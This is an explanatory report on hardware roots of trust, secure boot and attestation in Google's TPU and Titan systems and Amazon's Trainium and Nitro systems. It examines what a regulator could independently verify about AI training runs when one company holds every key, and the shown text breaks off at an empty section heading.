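# Roots of trust in cloud companies' own AI chips, and what regulators can verify

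## Custom AI chips, roots of trust and the roles one firm can hold

AI models run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic used to train and run them. Nvidia is the largest seller of these chips, but some hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, also design their own. Google has the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Amazon has Trainium and Microsoft has Maia. All three also build security hardware that controls how their servers start and which low-level software those servers accept. One firm can therefore design the chip, sign its software, run the data center and vouch for the result.

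Most customers can accept that arrangement, but a regulator may find it harder to do so. Suppose a law requires companies to report any training run above a certain size, or to run a model only with certain safeguards in place. A company can give the regulator signed records, produced by its own machines, of the software those machines loaded. The regulator would then need to know what it could learn from those records that the company could not have falsified.

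The answer depends partly on where the chips are, and TPUs are no longer only in Google's own data centers. Haranas (2026) reports in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* that Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told investors in October 2026 that the company now also supplies TPU systems to customers' data centers and to other providers such as Oracle.

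### TPU, Trainium and Maia

Google runs its Gemini models, Search, Photos and Maps on TPUs, and rents the chips to outside customers. Kurian counted more than 100 significant customers, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is among them. According to *Methodology*, the research group Epoch AI's guide to its chip estimates, Google designs the high-level architecture, while the chip company Broadcom does the physical design and places the manufacturing orders with TSMC in Taiwan.

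Google does not disclose how many TPUs it has. The newest public figure is Josh You's estimate, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. That makes nearly 1.3 million chips in six months, though some may not be running yet. The generation now generally available is Ironwood, the seventh. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon", including TPU 8tx, which Google aims at customers with sensitive data. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has already begun production shipments of another of the four, TPU 8i.

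Annapurna Labs, a chip designer that Amazon bought in 2015, designs Trainium with help from the design firms Marvell and Alchip. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents it out, and Anthropic is by far the largest outside user. Amazon said in February 2026 that it had "landed" over 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, which could mean either delivered or running. No comparable count exists for Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Trainium3SR, a variant for faster responses, entered limited preview on December 1, 2026, and that Trainium4 is due in 2027.

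Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that the company installs an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, or about 6,000 a day, but he did not limit the figure to Trainium. According to 鲍 (2026), *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese-language account of the October earnings call, Jassy also said that Amazon intends to offer Trainium outside AWS at the end of 2027.

Maia is the smallest of the three programs. Microsoft announced its first in-house accelerator, Maia 100, in November 2023. It designed the chip using its experience with workloads such as its Copilot assistant, and TSMC manufactured it. Microsoft does not publish how many Maia chips it has produced. The closest available evidence is Epoch AI's remark, in a comparison of computing power at the end of 2025, that Microsoft and Meta produce far fewer of their own chips than Google and Amazon do.

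### What happens when a server starts

A server contains several computers. The main processors run the customer's software, and the smaller controllers around them each have their own firmware, the low-level code stored in a device. Whoever controls the firmware can usually control the software above it or feed it false information, so security engineers start with the firmware.

AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes the order of events in an Amazon server. Details differ between makers, but the principle is the same for all of them.

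1. The power comes on. A security chip on the main board holds the main processors in reset, so they cannot run anything yet.
2. A separate controller starts from its boot ROM, code that became a fixed part of the chip at manufacture. No earlier code exists that could check it.
3. The controller measures and verifies the next stage of firmware, which sits in rewritable memory.
4. If nothing has changed, keys locked in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that guards keys and measurements, unlock the data for the next stage. If something has changed, the data stay encrypted and the server goes out of service.
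5. The controller checks the firmware on the main board, including the code that starts the main processors.
6. The security chip releases the main processors, and they boot from the firmware that has just passed the check. Where customers share the server, the controller then loads the hypervisor, the program that divides it among them.

The boot ROM, which holds the first code to run, and its keys form the root of trust, the hardware that a system must trust without being able to check it. An error in that code would undermine every later step, so AWS has applied mathematical verification to it.

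This sequence uses two kinds of check. Secure boot lets each piece of code run only if its signature is valid. Measurement records a cryptographic hash of the code or configuration as it loads, a short number that changes if anything in the file changes. If somebody installs an old version of the firmware with a known flaw, it passes a plain signature check because it still carries the maker's valid signature. But its measurement differs from that of the current version, so the old version can be detected from the record.

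A server loads many pieces of code, and protecting a separate record for each would be clumsy. The usual solution is a hash chain. The TPM has a register that software cannot set to a value of its choice. Software can only extend it, which means the TPM hashes the old value together with the new measurement and stores the result. In a toy version, the register starts at 0, and extending it means multiplying the old value by 37, adding the new measurement and keeping the last three digits.

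| Step | Code that loads | Measurement | Calculation | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Firmware | 412 | 37 × 0 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
| 2 | Hypervisor | 275 | 37 × 412 + 275 = 15,519 | 519 |
| 3 | Operating system | 860 | 37 × 519 + 860 = 20,063 | 063 |

If an attacker alters the hypervisor and its measurement becomes 276, the register holds 520 after step 2 and 100 after step 3. The final value is wrong even though the operating system is untouched. Loading the same three pieces in a different order also changes the final value (firmware, operating system, hypervisor gives 123).

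An attacker can easily defeat the toy arithmetic. After changing the hypervisor, the attacker needs only a third program whose measurement is 823 to return the register to 063. Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-256, whose output has 256 binary digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find such a program for them.

Amazon's sequence runs inside the server, and a failed check takes the machine out of service without any outsider needing to know. Attestation goes further by producing a signed statement of the machine's identity and measurements to convince another party. The party or service that checks the statement is called the verifier. Typically, the verifier first sends a fresh random number. The machine returns that number, the register's value and a list of the individual measurements. It signs the number and the value with a private key that belongs to that machine alone.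 The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old statement as current.

The verifier first checks the signature against a certificate, normally from the hardware's maker, which confirms that the key belongs to a genuine device. It then recomputes the hash chain from the list and checks whether the result matches the signed value. Finally, it compares the measurements with the reference values it accepts as correct, which in the toy example are 412, 275 and 860.

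The meaning of a match depends on where those reference values come from. The number 275 identifies a hypervisor, but the verifier can't tell from it what the hypervisor does. If the verifier got 275 from the company that wrote the code, a match shows that the machine loaded what the company says it should load. To learn more, somebody has to read the source code, compile it and confirm that the result has the measurement 275.

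### Who holds which role

An attestation therefore depends on several parties, any of which could undermine it. The chip's designer decides what the boot ROM does and could leave an exception in this code, on which every later check depends. The manufacturer could in principle alter the design when making the chip. Anyone who holds the identity keys, or can certify new ones, can produce valid attestations for machines that do not exist.

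Whoever holds the private firmware signing key decides what low-level code a chip will run. Abuse of this key is subtler, because the holder could sign firmware that records false measurements for everything that loads after it. The boot ROM's measurement of that firmware would still reveal the change, unless the same firm also supplies the reference values and lists the altered firmware as correct.

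The operator, the firm that physically controls and administers the machines, can open the case and tamper with the hardware, or choose which machines report to a verifier. Confidential computing tries to limit what the operator can reach by running workloads in trusted execution environments, hardware-isolated areas meant to keep code and data from the machine's own administrators. The verifier could accept evidence it should reject. The last role is the developer of the AI model, the party that most AI rules are about and the one with the clearest motive to have the records look right.

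The table shows who fills these roles in three common arrangements. The entries on keys for TPU and Trainium refer to the security hardware of the server around the accelerator.

| Role | Nvidia GPU rented from a cloud company | TPU in Google's cloud, running Gemini | Trainium in Amazon's cloud, running another company's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Nvidia | Google, with Broadcom | Amazon, with Marvell and Alchip |
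| Manufacturer | TSMC | TSMC | TSMC |
| Holder of the identity keys | Nvidia, which certifies a key inside each GPU | Google | Amazon |
| Holder of the firmware signing key | Nvidia | Google | Amazon |
| Operator | The cloud company | Google | Amazon |
| Verifier | Nvidia's service, or the customer using Nvidia's reference values | Google | Amazon; the customer for some of its own software |
| Developer of the AI model | The customer | Google | The customer, for example Anthropic |

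In the first arrangement, a cloud company that wanted to forge a GPU's attestation would need Nvidia's help, a stolen key or a successful attack on the chip. By helping, Nvidia would risk its reputation with thousands of other buyers. The separation shown in the column covers only the accelerator. Amazon's servers with third-party GPUs run under the same Amazon controller and hypervisor as its servers with Trainium, so a customer who rents an Nvidia GPU there still depends on Amazon for the rest of the machine.

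When Gemini runs on a TPU, the only other companies involved are those that help make the chip, and they have no part in running it. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) explain in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* that TPU 8t and TPU 8i now use Google's own Axion processor as the host, the general-purpose processor that feeds data to the accelerators. Google made the change for performance, but it also means that these servers have no Intel or AMD host processor that could sign a statement under another company's key.

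In the third arrangement, an outsider has a real interest in the answer, because the customer wants to know that its model is safe from Amazon. But the customer's interest differs from the regulator's. If the regulator is asking about the customer's own conduct, Amazon is the more independent source of evidence, although it earns money from the customer's business. The third arrangement can also turn into the second. On the day Trainium3SR entered preview, Amazon also announced Ergo, its own model, which runs on Trainium3. For Ergo, Amazon fills every role in the table except manufacture and part of the design work.

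The number of chips, a much simpler question, shows how much an independent source is worth. In early January 2026, Epoch AI first estimated Amazon's stock of Trainium2 at 2.5 million chips. It started from two large data centers, in Indiana and Mississippi, where satellite data and Amazon's own statements pointed to about a million chips, and scaled that up by guessing what share of the total the two sites held. A month later Amazon gave a figure of 1.4 million, which Epoch AI adopted. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI still says it is least confident in its Trainium estimates, and it describes the large data centers as "a robust floor".

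Estimates for TPUs are somewhat more reliable because they start from the revenue Broadcom reports to its investors, in accounts that Google does not prepare. But neither satellite images nor a supplier's revenue can show what the chips were computing. A regulator would need records from inside the machines for that, and in the second column of the table, Google holds all the keys to those records.

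## What Google publishes about Titan, Titanium and TPUs

Most of what outsiders know about those keys comes from Google. Since 2017 the company has described Titan, its own security chip, in blog posts, a white paper and web pages for security architects and auditors. These documents show how Google intends its systems to work, in enough detail that an inspector inside a data center could check many of the points. But nobody can tell from the documents alone whether the machines match them.

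Google notes on its security pages that they describe its systems at the time of writing and that those systems may change. Its page *Titan hardware chip* dates from January 2025, and its page on Titanium, the wider architecture around the chip, from September 2024. Both pages are older than Ironwood and the eighth-generation TPUs.

### How Titan controls start-up

Google designed the first Titan chips in 2014. Titan is a small microcontroller with its own processor, memory, random number generator and circuits for cryptography. Google puts it on server boards and on network equipment and other peripherals. A server's main processor reads its first firmware from a flash memory chip over a connection called the SPI bus. Titan sits on that bus between the two, so it can read every byte before the processor does.

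Google gives this order of events:

1. The power comes on. Titan holds the main processor in reset while Titan's own processor runs its boot ROM.
2. Titan tests its memory, including the boot ROM, for signs of tampering.
3. The boot ROM checks the signature on Titan's firmware. It also mixes the identity of that firmware into the chip's keys.
4. The boot ROM loads the firmware.
5. Titan's firmware checks the signature on the main processor's boot firmware. Until the check succeeds, the main processor cannot read the flash chip.
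6. Titan releases the main processor from reset, and it boots.
7. The boot firmware launches further code. It can measure each piece and send the measurements to Titan.

The order resembles Amazon's. Step 3 mixes the firmware's identity into its keys, so different firmware gets different keys. An old version with a valid signature still runs, but it cannot sign statements as the new version.

Google calls the result "first-instruction integrity", meaning that Google knows what the machine ran from the first instruction onward. *A Vendor-Agnostic Root of Trust for Measurement* (McCune and Altherr, 2017) defines the first instruction more narrowly, as the first data that the machine loads from rewritable storage. This excludes code that the manufacturer permanently built into the main processor, which Titan never reads. The definition includes code that Google may not fully understand, such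 as the firmware of Intel's Management Engine, a separate controller in Intel's chipsets, but Titan can still compare that firmware with a known value.

McCune and Altherr also explain why Titan sits on the bus. A TPM normally sits to one side, and a machine can ignore it until it needs one of the TPM's keys. Titan can stop the board at any time. Putting Titan there slows the bus, which has to give Titan time to decide. Google therefore keeps two copies of the firmware on the flash chip and does the slow writing and checking on the spare copy, which takes about twice the storage.

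The same paper argues for dividing trust between two companies. Many Intel servers have Intel's own start-up check, Boot Guard. An attacker would have to defeat both Boot Guard and Titan, which an insider at only one of the companies could not do. This was a good argument for the servers of 2017, but the hosts for TPU 8t and TPU 8i use Google's own Axion processor, so they lack a second company's check.

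Titan now covers more of Google's fleet than it did in 2017. That year, a month after Google unveiled the chip, its engineer Niels Provos told DatacenterDynamics that the root of trust could be a lockable firmware chip, a microcontroller running Google's code, or Titan, depending on the server. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, June 2026) describes Titan as "deployed across our fleet", but gives no count and mentions no exceptions.

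### Machine identity and sealed credentials

Titan chips receive their identity in a secure room at the plant of the contractor that packages and tests them. Nobody is in the room during the process. An automated handler connects each new chip to a device that Google calls a Scribe, which contains a Titan chip. The new chip generates a random secret and burns it into its own fuses. The Scribe never receives the secret. It collects a record with a public key derived from the secret, signs the record and passes it to Google's registry.

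The Scribe keeps its own signing key in memory that is erased when the power is cut, so a thief who unplugged and stole a Scribe would not get the key. When a server later joins Google's network, Google's systems check the registry for its Titan's public key.

These measures make it hard for the contractor to introduce a counterfeit, but they also make Google the only judge of which chips are genuine. Savagaonkar and Porter (2017), in *Titan in depth*, describe an offline certification authority whose keys protect the registry and which issues certificates only when a quorum of administrators act together. The quorum stops one dishonest employee from certifying a chip that does not exist, but it would not stop Google from doing so as a company.

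On its page about boot integrity, last updated in May 2024, Google explains how machines use these identities. Each production machine has a credential, which consists of a pair of keys and a certificate from Google's internal certificate authority. Machines check each other's certificates before they exchange traffic, so a machine without a working credential can't take part in any work. Google ties the credential to the machine's software by sealing it, that is, by encrypting it so that Titan will unlock it only after the machine has booted approved code:

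1. Google's automation starts a software update and tells the credential system which versions the machine should run.
2. The credential system asks the machine's Titan for a sealing key that works only if the machine boots those versions.
3. It compares the policy attached to the key with the intended versions. If they agree, it issues a credential.
4. It encrypts the credential with the sealing key.
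5. The encrypted credential goes onto the machine's disk, and Titan decrypts it at later boots.

At each boot, Titan measures the boot firmware, the boot firmware measures the system software (the kernel or hypervisor), and the system software measures userspace, where applications run. Titan can unlock the credential only if every measurement matches the policy. Otherwise, the machine gets no work until automated repairs have fixed it.

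The main use of these sealed credentials is revocation. If researchers find a flaw in version A of the kernel, Google can release version B, issue every machine a new credential sealed to B, and revoke the old ones. A machine that still boots A cannot unlock its new credential, and its old one no longer works. Machines that missed the update therefore lose access to the cluster without Google having to find them.

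Titan's own firmware can have flaws too, and Google handles them with keys numbered by firmware version. Firmware version 7 can obtain the keys for versions 1 to 7, but not the key for version 8. Google does not publish how the keys are derived, but a hash chain could provide this property. The chip would start with the key for the highest version and hash each key to get the one below it. Firmware with key 7 could then compute key 6, but would have to reverse the hash to get key 8. After a serious flaw in version 7, Google seals new credentials to key 8, so a chip still running version 7 cannot open them.

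Google calls a working credential "implicit attestation", because a machine can use it only if it has satisfied the policy. This is efficient inside one company, but an outsider who saw the credential would learn only that the machine had met Google's policy. The outsider would still need to see the policy to know which software it allows.

### Google's attestation of its own machines

Google also collects explicit attestations, which would be more useful to an outsider. *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines*, another Google page from May 2024, covers servers with several roots of trust, such as one for the main processor and one for a network card. For each machine, Google's control systems write a policy that lists each root of trust with its unique identity, its firmware version and the measurements it should report at each stage of start-up. Google signs the policy and stores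 it on the machine so that an outage elsewhere cannot delay the check.

The service that assigns jobs acts as the verifier. It checks the signed measurements from each root of trust against the policy before it gives the machine any work. According to Google, most failures come from bugs in new software, not attacks. A rollout that causes more and more failures stops automatically.

Google therefore already has a signed list of the hardware and software that should be in each machine under this system. A regulator could ask to see these lists. But Google writes the policy, signs it, runs the verifier and decides what happens to a machine that fails. Google itself warns that attestation is only as good as the process that builds the software.

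The lists may also omit what a regulator most wants to know. Google counts "workloads" as part of userspace, the top layer of the measured boot, but its worked examples concern kernels and firmware, and it doesn't describe how it would measure a training run.

Titan can also protect records of what happens after start-up. Each chip has a counter that only goes up. Titan pairs every log message with the next value of the counter and signs the pair, so a deleted message leaves a gap in the numbers and an altered one fails the signature check. As Savagaonkar and Porter point out, this exposes tampering even by an insider with full control of the machine's software. If a regulator received copies of the messages as Titan signed them, Google could not revise the log without contradicting those copies. The regulator would still learn nothing about events that Google had never set the machine to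 log.

### What Titanium adds

Titan is a separate chip with exposed wiring, so someone with access to the board could attach a device between it and the main processor and alter the data passing between them. Google includes this attack in its threat model and says it is working on a standard defense. The Titanium architecture adds a second root of trust inside the processor's own package, where it is much harder for an attacker to reach. For this, Google uses Caliptra, an open-source design that chipmakers build into their chips. Google treats the package as Titanium's security perimeter and distrusts every connector, circuit board and cable outside it.

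Caliptra measures the chip's firmware and configuration, including the debug settings, and signs the result with a key unique to that chip. Engineers need debug access to find out why a chip has failed, but Google calls it "the highest conceivable level of data access in server systems". Caliptra reports whether the debug interfaces are open, and Google's control system admits the machine to production only if the settings are as intended.

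Titanium's offload processors take over storage and network traffic from the main processor and encrypt it. The machine that holds a drive never permanently stores the keys for the drive's data, so a stolen drive is unreadable. Google can also make the release of those keys depend on a machine's hardware identity and firmware.

One exception is that some machine-learning infrastructure uses "proprietary transport security mechanisms", which Google does not explain. In its overview of infrastructure security, last updated in June 2024, Google also exempts some high-performance workloads from encryption, provided their traffic stays within the physical security of a data center. TPU clusters are obvious candidates for both exceptions, but Google does not say whether either applies to them.

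Google designs its own motherboards and leaves off connectors that an intruder could use. A separate network of signals links the roots of trust on a board, and one of those roots of trust holds backup firmware for critical devices. With the latest designs, Google can rebuild an entire machine from a single working Titan. Titanium also includes confidential computing on CPUs and GPUs for customers' sensitive workloads.

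The other protections concern people. An engineer needs another authorized engineer's approval to perform a sensitive operation. Google keeps the root keys of most services in offline hardware modules and safes, or spreads them over a group of servers that have to act together. The key that signs Titan's firmware is in an offline module controlled by a quorum. Google doesn't say how many people make up a quorum or mention any member from outside the company.

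### The attackers Google has in mind

Google names three kinds of attacker on the Titanium page. The table gives some of the attacks Google lists for each and the defenses it describes.

| Attacker | Examples of attacks | Google's defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue insider with physical access, such as a repair technician | Steal a drive; freeze a memory module and read it elsewhere; plug in a debugging tool; replace the firmware | Encrypted drives and memory; boards with few connectors; checks by Titan and Caliptra |
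| Rogue insider with logical access, such as a developer or administrator | Log in to a customer's virtual machine; take over a network router; install old firmware with known flaws | Approval by more than one person; encrypted traffic; revocation of old firmware |
| Outside attacker with logical access | Read another customer's data on a shared server; leave malicious firmware on a rented server for the next customer | Confidential computing; a full check of the machine between customers |

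The table does not include Google itself, and Google never considers that it might, as a company, sign firmware that records false measurements or put false reference values in a policy. It does consider that a compromised manufacturer could install malicious firmware, but every insider on its list is acting against the company's wishes. It comes closest to treating itself as a threat when it says that confidential computing isolates customers' work from Google's "administrative privileges", but the dangers it names there are unintended access by staff and faulty automated actions.

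That is a sensible choice for a company defending its fleet. For Google, a machine is in the correct state when it runs what Google intends. A regulator checking Google's conduct has to examine what Google intends, and none of these defenses helps with that.

*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), a review that Google commissioned, concluded that one of Google's TPU services protects users' data well against insiders "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides" to expose it.

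Savagaonkar and Porter write that Google designed Titan's logic in-house to reduce the chance of a hidden backdoor. This protects Google against a dishonest supplier, but someone worried about Google itself would prefer a chip from a supplier with its own reputation to lose.

### What Google says about TPUs

Google has published far less about the accelerators than about the servers around them. It mentions TPUs once on the Titanium page, where it says that Caliptra helps to build trust in the firmware of chips "such as CPUs, GPUs, and TPUs". It does not say which TPU generations. Google mentions only CPUs and GPUs in similar phrases elsewhere on the page, including in the description of confidential computing.

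Google is no more definite about Titan, which it says "might be paired with" a machine learning accelerator. That wording doesn't make clear whether Titan protects TPUs. Google signs the boot firmware of the processors that Titan protects, so if TPUs are among them, Google signs their firmware too.

Later documents name specific TPU generations. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), a paper on a service that runs Gemini models on phone users' private data, says that Google extended Titanium to TPU hardware starting with Trillium, the sixth generation. The service's root of trust is Titan, and the paper does not mention Caliptra. Google does not explain what the extension involved. It may have added new circuits inside the TPU or put a Titan chip beside it on the board, and the difference matters if an attacker could tamper with the wires between chips.

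The most specific evidence comes from *Ironwood* (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025), a set of slides for the Hot Chips conference in August 2025. *Ironwood* lists an integrated root-of-trust controller in the seventh-generation TPU, with hardware support for secure boot and for secure test and debug. It also lists two features of PCIe, the connection between the TPU and its host. Data Object Exchange provides a channel for structured messages between them, and Component Measurement and Authentication lets the host request proof of the TPU's identity and measurements of its firmware.

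An Ironwood chip therefore has the hardware to take part in attestation itself, instead of relying entirely on the server for it. The slides do not show whether Google uses these features in production, who receives the results, or which design the controller uses. The design may well be Caliptra, since Google calls Caliptra an "integrated root of trust" on its boot integrity page, but other designs would also fit that description.

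Google has published almost nothing about the root of trust in its eighth-generation TPUs. Gupta and Mugazambi give scalability, reliability and efficiency as the three pillars of TPU design; security is not among them. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) mentions no security features in its coverage of Google's talk on TPU 8t and TPU 8i, though a press report could easily have omitted them. Google Cloud advertises TPU 8tx for "secure and confidential inference", but its product page gives no details of the root of trust.

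The next table sets the statements about servers beside those about TPUs.

| Question | Servers with Titan | TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Which machines have the protection? | Google's whole fleet, as of June 2026 | Titanium from Trillium onward; an integrated root of trust in Ironwood; no details for TPU 8t or TPU 8i |
| Which root of trust is it? | Titan, with Caliptra inside some chips | Caliptra in unnamed generations; Titan in Private AI Compute; an unnamed design in Ironwood |
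| Who signs the firmware? | Google | No explicit statement |
| Who certifies the identity keys? | Google | Google, for the Titan keys in Private AI Compute; no statement about keys inside the TPU |
| Who can open the debug interfaces? | No statement, but Caliptra reports the settings to Google | No statement |
| Is traffic encrypted? | Yes, with exemptions | No statement about the links between TPUs |

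Google may have protections that it hasn't described publicly. It designs the TPU and probably signs the firmware too, but a regulator would want confirmation, because Broadcom does the physical design and other firms make the chips. The most important gap in what Google publishes concerns the debug interfaces. "Secure" debug normally means that somebody holds a key or password that opens the chip, and whoever holds it could bypass much of the root of trust's protection.

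Google could fill most of these gaps without helping an attacker, at least by its own standard. On the Titanium page, it endorses Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Under that principle, Google could publish the names of the TPU generations, the firmware signers and the quorum rules, since none of these is a key. It may have left them out more for commercial reasons than for security.

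In its published account, Google also assumes that it guards the building. In the June 2024 overview, it says that even its servers in other companies' data centers are behind its own cameras, metal detectors and biometric checks. Google wrote this before it began supplying TPUs to customers' data centers, where the customer may control who enters.

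## What Amazon publishes about Nitro and Trainium

Google requires a second engineer's approval before an administrator performs a sensitive operation. Amazon says it has gone further in its own cloud and removed any means for an administrator to reach a customer's data. This claim is based on the Nitro System, the hardware and software underneath Amazon's Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2). EC2 customers rent "instances", which are virtual machines or whole servers. Every instance type launched since the start of 2018 runs on Nitro, including those with Trainium.

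*The Security Design of the AWS Nitro System* (AWS, 2024) is a paper for customers who want to assess EC2 for sensitive work. It dates from February 2024, before Trainium2 was available, and mostly covers the server around the accelerator.

### How Nitro divides a server

On a conventional cloud server, the main processors run the customers' virtual machines alongside the provider's software for networking, storage, monitoring and management. Amazon moved that software onto separate computers called Nitro Cards, which plug into the main board. Annapurna Labs designs the chips on the cards, and Amazon's engineers write the firmware. The cards have a private network inside the server, and everything that enters or leaves the machine passes through them.

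The Nitro cards also encrypt customers' disks and network traffic. According to AWS, the keys exist in readable form only in the cards' volatile memory, where neither Amazon's operators nor code on the main processors can reach them.

One card, the Nitro Controller, provides the root of trust. It stores the firmware for the whole server on an encrypted drive and runs the start-up checks described earlier. The Nitro Security Chip, on the main board, extends the Controller's control to the main processors. After start-up, the chip controls access to the connections through which those processors could rewrite firmware. This matters most when a customer rents a "bare metal" server, which has no hypervisor. That customer has complete control of the main processors and could otherwise leave malicious firmware behind for the next customer.

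Amazon is inconsistent about which component is the root of trust. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), a set of conference slides by an Amazon vice president, calls the Security Chip the root of trust. The inconsistency is probably loose wording, but an inspector would need to know which chip holds the first code to run and the keys.

Amazon designed the Nitro Hypervisor to do little more than divide the server among instances. It has no networking software, no general-purpose file system and no shell for administrators to type commands. The Controller supplies a signed copy of the hypervisor through a read-only drive at start-up. An attacker who broke into the hypervisor would find few tools and no connection to Amazon's network.

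Amazon can replace the hypervisor and the cards' firmware while customers' instances keep running, and customers barely notice. This lets it fix security flaws quickly, without waiting for restarts. But a server can then be running different code from what it started with, so measurements taken at start-up may be out of date. In its account of these live updates, AWS mentions that the new code is signed but doesn't mention a new measurement.

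### What administrators can do

"By design the Nitro System has no operator access," AWS writes. Nobody at the company, whatever their privileges, can log in to a server, read an instance's memory or read a customer's encrypted disks. Administrators work through a limited set of APIs, or predefined commands, and none of the commands returns customer data. The launch of an instance with Trainium would go roughly as follows:

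1. One of EC2's management services sends a launch command to the Nitro Controller.
2. The Controller authenticates the sender, checks that this service may give this command, and logs it.
3. The Controller passes the command to the hypervisor over a private channel.
4. The hypervisor sets aside memory and processor cores, and assigns the accelerators to the new instance.
5. The instance starts. Its data move directly between it and the Nitro Cards, which encrypt what they store or send.
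6. From time to time, the management services ask the Controller for performance metrics and for its log of commands.

In step 6, the Controller waits for the request. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that no Nitro component initiates communication with the one outside it. The hypervisor responds to the Controller, and the Controller responds to the management services. Any attempt to send an unrequested message is therefore a sign of a bug or a break-in, and it raises an alarm.

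The design makes faults harder for Amazon to diagnose, because its engineers cannot examine a faulty production server in place. When a problem is too subtle to diagnose from outside, they ask the customer to help reproduce it on special Nitro hardware for debugging. Amazon therefore has Nitro machines that give engineers wider access, and customers rely on it to keep those machines out of production.

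Customers also rely on Amazon's control of the firmware. AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System* describes how Amazon updates it. Amazon's engineers write the code, and at least one other team member and a senior engineer from a separate review program review each change. Amazon's security team also examines significant changes. An automated pipeline then builds and tests the code, signs it with a private key that only the pipeline can use, and logs every signature. A separate system installs the new version in waves and reverses the change if servers start having problems.

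A dishonest engineer would have a hard time getting a hidden access command through this review and signing process. But every reviewer works for Amazon, and AWS mentions no outsider who sees the code before release or reads the log of signatures. If Amazon itself decided to add such a command, the same pipeline would sign it and the same live update would install it, so "no operator access" describes only the firmware Amazon has chosen to run so far.

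### What covers Trainium

Amazon also applies the claim to its accelerators. In *A secure approach to generative AI with AWS*, a post from April 2024, AWS includes Trainium among the hardware that Nitro protects. AWSInsider's *How Nitro System Became the Key to AWS' AI Security Efforts* quotes the more specific claim that no Amazon employee can access the data customers send to an accelerator.

Amazon describes no separate mechanism for keeping its administrators out of the accelerators. Its reasoning seems to be that the hypervisor assigns each accelerator to one customer's instance, and an administrator who can't log in to the server can't get at the accelerator inside it. That argument is reasonable for remote administrators but weaker for a technician who can open the case. To guard against technicians, AWS relies on guards, cameras and logs of who enters the building. Encrypted memory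 and encrypted links between chips would be a second defense.

Amazon had announced plans for such a defense. The last of the three principles for AI infrastructure in the April 2024 post was that all externally accessible links between devices must be encrypted. AWS said it planned to offer an "end-to-end encrypted flow" on Trainium2 and on servers with Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. As AWS described it, a customer would keep sensitive data, such as a model's weights, encrypted with a key in Amazon's key management service. The service would release the key only after checking the application that asked for it. The application would then decrypt the data and load it into the accelerator.

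In September 2025, AWS (2025) announced "EC2 instance attestation", which lets a customer verify the software on an instance, including the application. It also works on instances with AI chips. In *AWS re:Invent 2025*, an automatic transcript of an Amazon talk, Kazuya describes how the key service can use the result.

Amazon's wording in 2024 ("decrypt and load") suggests that the main processor decrypts the data before they reach Trainium. If so, the weights would travel to Trainium in readable form unless something also protected that connection. Amazon said at the time that Trainium2 would offer "secure communications between devices", but it has not clearly confirmed that the feature shipped, or explained how it works.

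On its page about confidential computing, AWS says that instance memory is always encrypted on servers with recent processors, starting with Amazon's Graviton2, AMD's EPYC Milan and Intel's Ice Lake, which are all CPUs. The page has no equivalent entry for Trainium's own memory (144 GiB on Trainium3), which holds the weights while a model runs. This memory is in the same package as the processor, which makes it harder to tap than a separate module, so encrypting it is less urgent than encrypting the links, which leave the package.

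**Links.** Newer Nitro Cards encrypt network traffic between instances, but Trainium chips also exchange data directly with each other. In AWS's specifications, each Trainium3 can move 2,560 gigabytes a second over these links. The newest Nitro Card handles 1.6 terabits (200 gigabytes) a second, so one chip's traffic at the maximum rate would fill almost 13 cards. Any encryption of these links would have to happen in the Trainium chips.

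Instance attestation covers the software that the main processor loads. A customer could use it to confirm that an instance loaded the right Trainium driver, but not that the driver is communicating with a genuine Trainium3 running unaltered firmware. To prove that, the accelerator would need its own key, as Nvidia's GPUs have, and Amazon has not described one. Google has disclosed more, since its Ironwood slides at least list a root of trust inside the TPU and a way for the host to query it.

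Rackspace's *Highlights from Monday Night Live* reports that Amazon extended attestation to its Graviton4 processor itself, in a chain that begins at the factory, and protected the traffic between processors and over PCIe, the standard connection to other devices. Trainium's product page lists Graviton as the host CPU, so some of this protection may extend to the accelerator. On that page, AWS sums up security in two words, "Nitro secures". A server with a Graviton host, like one with Google's Axion, also has no Intel or AMD processor whose maker could vouch for part of the server.

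AWS's re:Invent conference in December 2026 did little to fill these gaps. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) quotes AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, on the seventh generation of Nitro, which has four times the bandwidth of the sixth, and on Trainium4, which should deliver ten times Trainium3's computing power in a 4-bit number format. Servers with Trainium4 should enter production in the second half of 2027. Garman mentioned security only in general terms.

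The new Trainium3SR gives Amazon one more connection to protect. Dotson writes that Trainium3 reads the user's prompt, and then a second chip with fast built-in memory generates the answer. Data from the user's conversation must therefore pass between the two chips. Dotson repeats that Nitro prevents Amazon's employees from accessing customers' data, but does not say how Amazon secures this connection.

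| Protection | Server around the accelerator | Trainium itself |
|---|---|---|
| No access for Amazon's staff | Nitro's design, and a clause in the contract | Amazon says yes, and gives no mechanism beyond Nitro |
| Encrypted memory | Yes, for recent CPUs | No statement |
| Encrypted links | Network traffic between instances, with newer Nitro Cards | "Secure communications" announced for Trainium2 in 2024; no clear confirmation |
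| Own identity and attestation | Yes, for the instance's software; also for the Graviton4 processor | No statement |
| Firmware signed by | Amazon | No explicit statement; probably Amazon |

Amazon may have built more than it describes. The Controller manages the firmware of "other components" in the server, which could well include Trainium. But a regulator would have to ask Amazon for the details before relying on any entry in the right-hand column.

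### What the contract adds

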